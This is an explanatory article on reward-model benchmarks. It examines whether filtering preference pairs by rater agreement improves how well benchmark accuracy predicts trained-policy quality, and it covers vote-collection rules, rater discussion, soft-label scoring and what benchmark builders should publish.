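### Why noisy votes can still predict

Single, unchecked votes can still predict outcomes because random label errors move every score towards 50% by the same proportion, which leaves the correlation between scores and outcomes unchanged. Only sampling error weakens the correlation. With this many votes, sampling error is less than half a percentage point even if a third of them are ties, while the standard deviation of the nine accuracies is about 3 points.

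Cleaner labels should therefore do little to improve how well a benchmark this large predicts the trained policy's performance, although they could help a benchmark with a few hundred pairs. Filtering affects a large benchmark's predictions mainly by changing which pairs it includes.

The second column of the table comes closest to testing that effect. It covers only pairs with similar responses, and its correlation with the outcome is 0.70, almost the same as for all votes. Similar responses can still differ a lot in quality, so this is only weak evidence that restricting the test to subtler comparisons neither helps nor hurts.

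Clean labels may not be enough to make a benchmark predict the trained policy. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots, then compared this ranking with the one from human votes, where averaging many votes per chatbot removes most of the random noise. How well a reward model ranked the chatbots had almost no correlation with how good its trained policy was. Skywork-Gemma-27B matched the human ranking best of all the reward models tested, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and its policy finished close to last.

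The correlation could also be inflated because both the benchmark and the outcome come from the votes of Chatbot Arena users. A baseline that prefers longer responses matched 59.8% of the benchmark's votes, beating three of the nine reward models. The reward models' accuracy on votes where the shorter response won had a correlation of −0.36 with the policies' scores. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but one would expect it if reward models that favour length train policies whose longer responses appeal to the same voters. Filtering by rater agreement wouldn't remove a preference that most voters share. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the human-preference correlations fell slightly.

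### Verified answers and the original RewardBench

Preference Proxy Evaluations has a second part with much more reliable labels, because a program assigns them. It samples 32 responses from one model to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming tasks. For the accuracy test, each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response from that model. Policy optimization depends on such same-model comparisons.

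Average accuracy on this part has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores, slightly below the 0.71 for the raw votes. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because people don't always prefer the correct answer. That explanation is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish 0.60 from 0.71.

They also report a negative correlation for the original RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues had built that benchmark from carefully checked pairs, many with an obvious winner, so one might conclude that clean and easy pairs make bad predictors. But the nine reward models were chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores. Selecting models in this way narrows the range of their scores, which weakens any correlation:

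correlation among selected models = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation among all reward models, and u is the selected models' standard deviation as a fraction of the full group's. If ρ were 0.7 and u were 0.3, the expected correlation among the selected models would be 0.28, and a sample of nine would show a negative correlation about a quarter of the time. RewardBench may therefore have been good at screening out poor reward models without being a reliable way to choose among the good ones.

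The training method limits the conclusions further. DPO used responses that the original model had written before training, so the policies could not find new responses that exploited a reward model's errors. The reward model's scores also differed widely within each training pair. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses outscores a random other one by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, compared with an average gap of 1.13 between two random responses. An experiment with PPO might depend more on close comparisons. Frick and colleagues caution that their results apply to one base model and one training method.

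### Filtered pairs and best-of-eight

Multimodal RewardBench 2 applied the filters that Preference Proxy Evaluations did not use. Hu and colleagues tested whether its scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling on four existing tests, one for each of the benchmark's tasks. On each test, two base models, one strong and one weaker, generated eight responses to every prompt, and seven judges picked a winner through a knockout tournament. The researchers excluded GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because the tests often use them for scoring. One test had supplied some of the benchmark's prompts, so they removed the overlapping pairs from the benchmark.

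The correlation between a judge's benchmark accuracy and the quality of its selections was above 0.8 in all eight cases. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised the score of FLUX, an image generator, from 73% to 79%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on visual reasoning problems from 32% to 45%.

This shows that a heavily filtered benchmark can predict best-of-n results, so the filters didn't remove everything useful. It doesn't show that the filters helped. A correlation of 0.8 from seven judges is compatible with a true correlation as low as about 0.1. Eight such results are more convincing than one, but they aren't independent, because they use the same judges. The general-purpose judges on this benchmark also range from 51% to 76% in average accuracy. If the seven cover much of that range, almost any reasonable test would put them in roughly the right order.

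The roughly 2,900 pairs that raters voted on and Hu and colleagues then filtered out could provide a direct comparison. If the judges' accuracy on these pairs predicted the best-of-eight results as well as their accuracy on the retained pairs did, filtering would not have improved prediction. If accuracy on the discarded pairs did not predict the results at all, that would support leaving those pairs out.

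### RewardBench 2 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues have by far the largest sample, with 113 reward models. They used each one to select among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven tests that include mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and average results on these tests was 0.87. Sampling error alone would put the true value between about 0.82 and 0.91, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the reward models came from the same few base models and datasets.

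RewardBench 2 gets its labels mainly from programs, language models and manual checks rather than human votes, but its section on factual questions has an agreement filter. Malik and colleagues asked two language models which responses were accurate and dropped the items on which the two disagreed, roughly 30% of the total. This section had the highest correlation with best-of-16 results, while the Ties section had one of the lower correlations.

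The seven tests mostly measure factual accuracy or correct answers, so this result doesn't show that clear pairs are better in general. A reward model's ability to recognize that "red" and "green" are equally good answers matters little on these tests. Malik and colleagues point out that a weak correlation with the tests doesn't make that ability worthless.

The choice of Tulu also favoured wide gaps in quality between responses. The researchers first tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 responses from each were correct, and results on different tests stopped correlating. They chose Tulu, a weaker model, because its responses varied more in quality. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a setting where the reward model had bad responses to avoid. The strong policies that developers most want to improve produce fewer bad responses.

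The same researchers also trained policies with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT and using 17 reward models. The next table gives correlations calculated from their published scores. The best-of-16 column uses the same reward models, so the columns differ only in how the developer uses the reward.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
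| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the lowest scorer | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Those scoring at least 49.8% | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Those matched to the policy | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

One very bad reward model accounts for most of the overall PPO correlation. It scored 6.1% on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 38.0%, far below the starting policy's 54.1%. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on reversed preferences, and the benchmark was good at identifying these.

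Among the 14 decent reward models, higher benchmark scores were associated with worse policies. The best scorer, at 72.9%, raised the policy's score only from 54.1% to 54.5%, while a reward model that scored 55.6% raised it to 60.7%. The best scorer was built from a different version of Llama than the policy. The researchers found that PPO helped much less when there was such a mismatch, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

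The nine matched reward models scored between 49.8% and 68.7% on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5% and 60.7%. Two reward models with the same listed training settings produced policies 0.8 points apart, so most of the variation among the nine policies could be chance. No filter could have made the benchmark predict differences that small, and researchers who included a few mismatched reward models could easily mistake the effect of the mismatch for a fault in the test pairs.

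### Personal preferences and six reward models

Personalized RewardBench is designed to have wide quality gaps between the responses in each pair. Ma and colleagues tested how well it predicts the trained policy's performance, using six reward models and a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model graded the policy's responses against each user's list of wishes.

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the graded results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation. Both values are higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 they found for two older personalized benchmarks, but a random ordering of six reward models would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They cite narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy as proof that the rankings are robust. Those intervals show that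 the benchmark measured each model precisely, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from comparing only six models.

The reward model with the lowest accuracy, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best results under both methods. Its results were just as hard to predict in Shang and colleagues' experiments. Ma and colleagues also ran PPO without a KL penalty, and two of their six policies were worse on average than the untrained one. Unstable training may therefore explain some of the mismatch between accuracy and outcome.

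### Why the four studies don't settle the matter

The table puts the results side by side. The correlations for Personalized RewardBench compare ranks, and the others compare scores.

| Benchmark | Source of labels | Reward models or judges | Use of the reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick and colleagues | One unfiltered vote per pair | 9 | DPO | 0.77 reported, 0.71 for accuracy on all votes |
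| Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues | Filtered votes on three tasks, checked answers and reasoning on the fourth | 7 | Best-of-8 | Above 0.8 in eight cases |
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | Programs, language models and manual checks | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | The same | 17 | PPO | 0.72, or 0.21 without the lowest scorer |
| Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues | Responses written to follow or avoid a user's wishes | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 |
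| Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues | The same | 6 | PPO | 0.37 |

In the first three rows, filtered or checked labels appear to predict slightly better than raw votes, but the labels may not be the reason, because the rows also differ in how developers used the reward. RewardBench 2's results show how much that use matters. Best-of-n is close to what a benchmark tests, while training also depends on other factors, such as the match between the reward model and the policy.

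The studies also differ in the range of reward models they test. By the formula for range restriction, RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 would shrink to about 0.5 if its reward models had only a third of the spread. This is below the 0.71 for raw votes, which came from nine models picked for being good. The benchmarks also contain different prompts and responses, and the studies measure success in different ways, from human votes to exact answers. None of their main experiments changes only the filter.

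### An experiment that changes only the filter

Such an experiment needs one pool of pairs to filter in several ways. About 6,000 pairs would be enough, roughly the number that Hu and colleagues' raters judged. Both responses in a pair should come from the policy the researchers plan to optimize. Three raters would judge each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. The label would always be the response that the average rating favors, and researchers would exclude pairs that average 0 from every accuracy calculation.

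The researchers would then score each reward model on several versions of the test.

| Version | Pairs included | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All pairs | Baseline |
| Agreement filter | All three raters prefer the same response | Tests the usual rule |
| Margin filter | Average rating is above 1 or below −1 | Tests the usual rule |
| Random subsets | As many pairs as each filter keeps, drawn at random | Separates the effect of filtering from that of having fewer pairs |
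| Discarded pairs | Only the pairs that a filter removes | Shows whether they predict anything |
| Discarded pairs, relabelled | The same pairs, with labels from nine new raters | Shows whether noisy labels hid their value |

The number of reward models matters more than the number of pairs. Suppose the true correlation with the outcome is 0.7 for the filtered score and 0.5 for the full score, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. An experiment with nine reward models would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 27 reward models, or about 90 if the correlations were 0.7 and 0.6.

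All the reward models should be good enough for a developer to consider using, since a single very bad model can produce a high correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality. They should also share a base model with the policy and be trained on similar prompts. Researchers could make the reward models differ by varying the training data, settings and random seed.

The experiment would then use each reward model for both best-of-16 and PPO, with the same prompts, KL penalty and amount of training. At least two PPO runs per reward model would show how much of the variation is due to chance. The experiment should include at least one weak and one strong policy, because close comparisons may matter more when most responses are already good.

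Raters who had no part in the benchmark should compare the optimized policies without knowing which is which. At the rate Frick and colleagues used, about 2,000 comparisons per policy, 30 policies would need about 30,000 votes, since each vote compares two policies. The researchers must keep all of these votes, including ties and slight preferences, because filtering them in the same way as the benchmark would favour the filtered benchmark.

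The main result would be how much the correlation for the filtered test differs from the correlation for random subsets of the same size, with an error margin that accounts for the choice of reward models. A second analysis would test whether accuracy on the discarded pairs improves the forecast once accuracy on the kept pairs is known. An improvement would mean that the filter removes useful information, but if there is none even after relabelling, builders can drop those pairs without making forecasts worse. The researchers should also report how good a policy each version of the benchmark would have led a developer to choose, because a benchmark can have a high correlation and still rank the wrong reward model first.

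A simpler test would need no new votes or training. MultiPref already has four graded votes on each of 10,000 pairs, and Malik and colleagues have best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. Anyone with access to the models could score them on MultiPref with and without each filter, excluding any model trained on MultiPref, and see which version of the benchmark best predicts the best-of-16 results. The findings would apply only to best-of-n sampling on tests whose questions mostly have right answers, where close pairs probably matter least.

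## Ways to keep close pairs with trustworthy labels

A benchmark can include close pairs without accepting a 40% label error rate. Its builders can collect more votes, let raters discuss each pair, use pairs whose labels don't depend on votes, or change the scoring so it doesn't require a single right answer.

### More votes, spent unevenly

On a near-tie where each rater picks the better response 60% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 65% of the time. The majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 raters. Giving every pair that many votes would waste most of them, because on a clear pair, where each rater is right 90% of the time, the majority of three is already right 97% of the time.

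Builders don't know in advance which pairs are close, but they can find out as the votes come in. One simple rule is to keep asking new raters until one response leads by three votes. If each rater is right with probability p, then

chance of a correct label = p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

This is also the accuracy of the labels that survive a three-rater unanimity filter, but the voting rule keeps every pair.

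In a pool of 500 clear pairs and 500 near-ties, collecting seven votes on every pair would take 7,000 votes and label 71% of the near-ties correctly. The lead-by-three rule would need about 5,900 votes, averaging 3.7 per clear pair and 8.1 per near-tie, and would label 77% of the near-ties correctly. Both methods would label over 99% of the clear pairs correctly.

The best number of votes per pair also depends on how easily the builder can get more pairs. The table shows what it would take, under the earlier formula for label noise, to compare two reward models as precisely as with 1,000 perfectly labelled near-ties.

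| Voting rule | Votes per near-tie | Correct labels | Near-ties needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 1 | 60% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Majority of 3 | 3 | 65% | 11,400 | 34,000 |
| Majority of 25 | 25 | 85% | 2,100 | 52,000 |
| Stop when one response leads by 3 | 8.1 on average | 77% | 3,400 | 28,000 |
| Stop when one response leads by 5 | 19.2 on average | 88% | 1,700 | 33,000 |

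Collecting one vote per pair requires the fewest votes if pairs are plentiful. That suits Chatbot Arena, where users supply the prompts, and Frick and colleagues rely on the large number of votes to average out individual errors. It wouldn't suit DeepResearch RewardBench, which has only 331 groups of long reports. Collecting votes on each pair until one response leads by three requires about a seventh as many pairs and only about 10% more votes.

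Even if neither response is better, one will take a three-vote lead after nine votes on average. Builders therefore need to cap the number of votes and record a pair that reaches the cap as unresolved. Extra votes also don't resolve pairs that divide raters or correct biases that most raters share.

### Discussion between raters

Raters can also discuss the images and agree on labels. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts in generative AI work in pairs to label a benchmark of edited images. (This benchmark shares the name EditReward-Bench with Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but the two are different.) The two experts discuss five edits of the same picture and agree on a ranking, which can include ties. If they put one image first, two joint second and two joint last, the ranking gives eight preference pairs, and Luo and colleagues drop the two ties.

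A test of the method compared four experts who worked alone with four pairs who discussed the same images. The table gives the rate of full agreement among the four individuals and among the four pairs.

| Criterion | Individuals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Preserving the rest of the picture | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Discussion also raised agreement between the annotators of DeepResearch RewardBench, from the 63% that Liu and colleagues first measured to about 85%.

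Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels. Suppose three raters each have a 60% chance of being right about a near-tie, and anyone outvoted switches to the majority's choice after discussion. Agreement between any two of them rises from 52% to 100%, but their shared label is right only 65% of the time, the same as a majority vote without discussion. The increase in agreement in DeepResearch RewardBench could partly come from such switching, because the 85% measures agreement among the same raters who had just persuaded one another.

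Conformity is a less convincing explanation for the *EditScore* result, which measures agreement between separate pairs of experts. If one expert in each pair gave in to the other, the pair's ranking would be one person's ranking, and separate pairs would agree no more often than individuals do. Luo and colleagues think discussion helps because one person can easily miss a small distortion in the background. This is plausible because an expert who missed a distortion can look again once a colleague points it out. The same should be true of a factual error in a research report. But if two people differ only in taste, there is no error to point out, and the more confident person may get their way.

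The experiment has two limits, however. Each pair's ranking used two people's judgment, so combining two independent rankings without discussion might have produced part of the improvement. Most of the comparisons also seem to have been easy. Four independent raters would agree fully 79% of the time only if each chose the better image about 94% of the time. On near-ties, where each might have a 60% chance of choosing the better image, all four would agree only about 16% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether discussion helps on near-ties.

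Discussion takes more time per sample and turns two or more independent votes into one. Benchmark builders can limit this loss of independence by having raters record a private verdict before and after they talk. They could also include some pairs with a known answer and check whether discussion moves raters towards it.

### Labels that don't come from votes

For some prompts, a program can check which response is right. Preference Proxy Evaluations labels its correctness pairs this way. Each pair has a right and a wrong response from the same model. Frick and colleagues took the prompts from five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions. They collected responses from four language models, 32 per prompt, and graded them with the benchmarks' answer keys or unit tests.

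They generally dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were correct. This removes very easy prompts and some where a model reached the right answer by luck. It can't remove every lucky guess, because a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Some "correct" responses may therefore contain worse reasoning than the incorrect responses they are ranked above.

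These pairs can be very hard for reward models. Athene-RM-70B had the best average of the reward models tested, at 69%, but chose the correct response only 59% of the time on science questions. A baseline that prefers longer responses got 31% on programming, well below chance, so a reward model can't do well there just by favouring length.

Being sure of a pair's label doesn't make the pair close in quality, though. Two solutions to a maths problem may be identical until the last line, where one drops a minus sign. A reward model may struggle to tell them apart, but the quality gap is wide because anyone who checks the answers will strongly prefer the correct one. Two good letters of condolence may be nearly equal in quality and have hardly a sentence in common. Correctness pairs can test whether a reward model detects small but decisive differences, but not whether it prefers the letter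 that most people like slightly better, or whether it greatly exaggerates the difference.

Li and colleagues know which video in each IsoVRBench pair should be better because they deliberately make the other one worse, using one of eight methods. Two methods rearrange the original's frames, either by shuffling segments or by holding frames to make the motion stutter. Three generate new material with one thing changed: the motion between fixed frames, one attribute in the prompt, or the number of denoising steps the generator takes to turn random noise into a picture. The last three use a weaker generator. People checked 45 pairs for each method instead of labelling all 1,000. They agreed with the intended label at least 98% of the time for six methods, 93% for held frames, and 84% for fewer denoising steps.

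The strength of the damage controls how hard the pairs are to judge. The original videos used 50 denoising steps and the damaged ones used 8. When Li and colleagues made the difference smaller by using 16 steps for the damaged videos, eight of the nine reward models became less accurate, by 7.4 to 14.2 percentage points on the pairs they didn't score as ties.

A benchmark builder could use this to create near-ties deliberately. Raters would judge a sample of pairs at several levels of damage, and the builder would choose a level at which about 60% of raters prefer the original. This would take far fewer votes than labelling every pair separately. But some lightly damaged videos would look better than the original by chance, so the labels would no longer be certain. If the damage became too slight for anyone to see, the label would still show which video had more denoising steps, but not which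 one people prefer.

Artificial flaws may also differ from the ones that generators produce. Frick and colleagues criticise benchmarks that make rejected responses by altering good ones, because this biases what errors look like, and they sample natural errors instead. Li and colleagues' training results only partly answer this objection. They trained a reward model on 160,000 damaged pairs and no human preferences. Compared with VideoReward, a model of the same size trained on human labels, it was 3.8 points more accurate on one set of human preferences and 1.7 to 5.2 points less accurate on three others. People preferred videos from the generator trained with it in 56% of 240 votes, but the votes covered only 80 prompts, so the lead could be due to chance.

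### Scoring against the share of votes

Builders can also keep the disagreement in the answer key. A soft label is the share of raters who preferred a response, so if three of five raters chose A, the soft label is 0.6. Fang and colleagues train reward models on soft labels, and a benchmark can use them for scoring. If the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability q, its scores on this pair are

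log loss = −[0.6 × ln(q) + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)]

Brier score = 0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

Lower is better for both.

| Predicted chance of A | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 60% | Right | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 50% | No choice | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 40% | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Accuracy gives the first two predictions the same credit. By the other two measures, a prediction of 40% is better than one of 90%, even though it favours the less popular response, because the raters were almost evenly split and 40% is closer to that split.

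Fang and colleagues' results depend on the choice of measure. They trained two standard reward models on MultiPref, one with soft labels and one with majority labels, and tested both on Frick and colleagues' human votes. Majority labels lowered accuracy only from 59.3% to 57.1%, but they worsened the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.295. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the majority-label model's probabilities were worse than a constant guess, even though it usually picked the more popular response. On RewardBench, whose pairs were carefully checked, the majority-label model did better on both accuracy (75.9% against 71.7%) and Brier score. With training data from HelpSteer3, soft labels did better on both benchmarks, so the ranking doesn't always reverse between them.

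A soft label from five votes is imprecise. Evenly split raters will produce a three-to-two vote for A 31% of the time. This imprecision matters little when averaging over many pairs, because the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true share, even if each pair has only one vote. But soft labels work poorly with the lead-by-three rule, which would stop at three unanimous votes on 28% of near-ties and make them look much clearer than they are.

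Reward models also differ in the scale of their scores, and some were never trained to give probabilities, so a fair test should first fit one scaling factor for each model on separate pairs. Even then, log loss and Brier scores are less relevant for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Distinguishing a near-tie from a divided pair also requires graded votes, because both can have a soft label of 0.6.

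### Separate accuracies for clear and close pairs

A benchmark that keeps accuracy as its measure can report it separately by level of rater agreement and by quality gap. In the earlier two-model example, separate figures would have shown that one model was better on clear pairs and the other on near-ties. Readers can then decide how much each group matters to them.

Benchmark builders should use one set of votes to group pairs by agreement and another to label them. Otherwise the unanimous group's labels will look more reliable than they are, just as they do after a unanimity filter. With six votes per pair, three can determine the group and the other three the label. Builders should also compare the reward model's accuracy in each group with a human reference for that group, such as how often a new rater matches the label, because 65% may be poor on clear pairs and excellent on near-ties.

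The main drawback is less precise accuracy estimates for each group. In a group of 200 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a benchmark of 1,000 pairs is too small to divide into many groups.

A little evidence suggests that accuracy in a reward model's weak areas is worth measuring separately. Frick and colleagues reported accuracy by prompt type and found that scores based on each reward model's weaker categories predicted the trained policy's performance slightly better, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Nine reward models are too few to establish such a small improvement, and the categories were based on prompt type rather than rater agreement. But researchers could run the same analysis on close pairs if benchmarks reported results for them separately.

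### What a benchmark should publish

Benchmark builders will keep disagreeing about filters, and readers can test a filter's effect only if they have the data from before it was applied.

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every vote, with an anonymous code for each rater and the exact wording and numbering of the options | Apply a different filter, calculate soft labels, and look for careless or biased raters |
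| Votes from before and after any discussion or review | See how many verdicts changed and in which direction |
| Discarded pairs, including those that models screened out | Undo the filter and test whether these pairs help predict the trained policy |
| Each threshold, in the order of use, with the number of pairs it removed | Reproduce the benchmark and compare its filter with others |
| Rankings of reward models under several thresholds | See whether the choice of filter decides which model wins |

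The first item is already practical. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were released with individual votes, so Zhang and colleagues could study divided pairs and Fang and colleagues could calculate soft labels. Li and colleagues published accuracies under two rules for ties, so readers can see that one model moves from seventh place to second when the rule changes.

Publishing all the pairs and votes makes it easier for developers to train on the test set, deliberately or by accident. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that they can collect new votes at any time. Benchmark builders who can't do that could release all the votes for half the pairs, keep the other half private, and publish rankings for both halves at each threshold. If the leading reward models keep their order whether the minimum average rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, a developer can ignore the filter. If the order changes,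 a developer who plans to sample from one strong policy should give more weight to the ranking that includes close pairs. A developer who only wants to rule out bad reward models can use the ranking with the strictest threshold.
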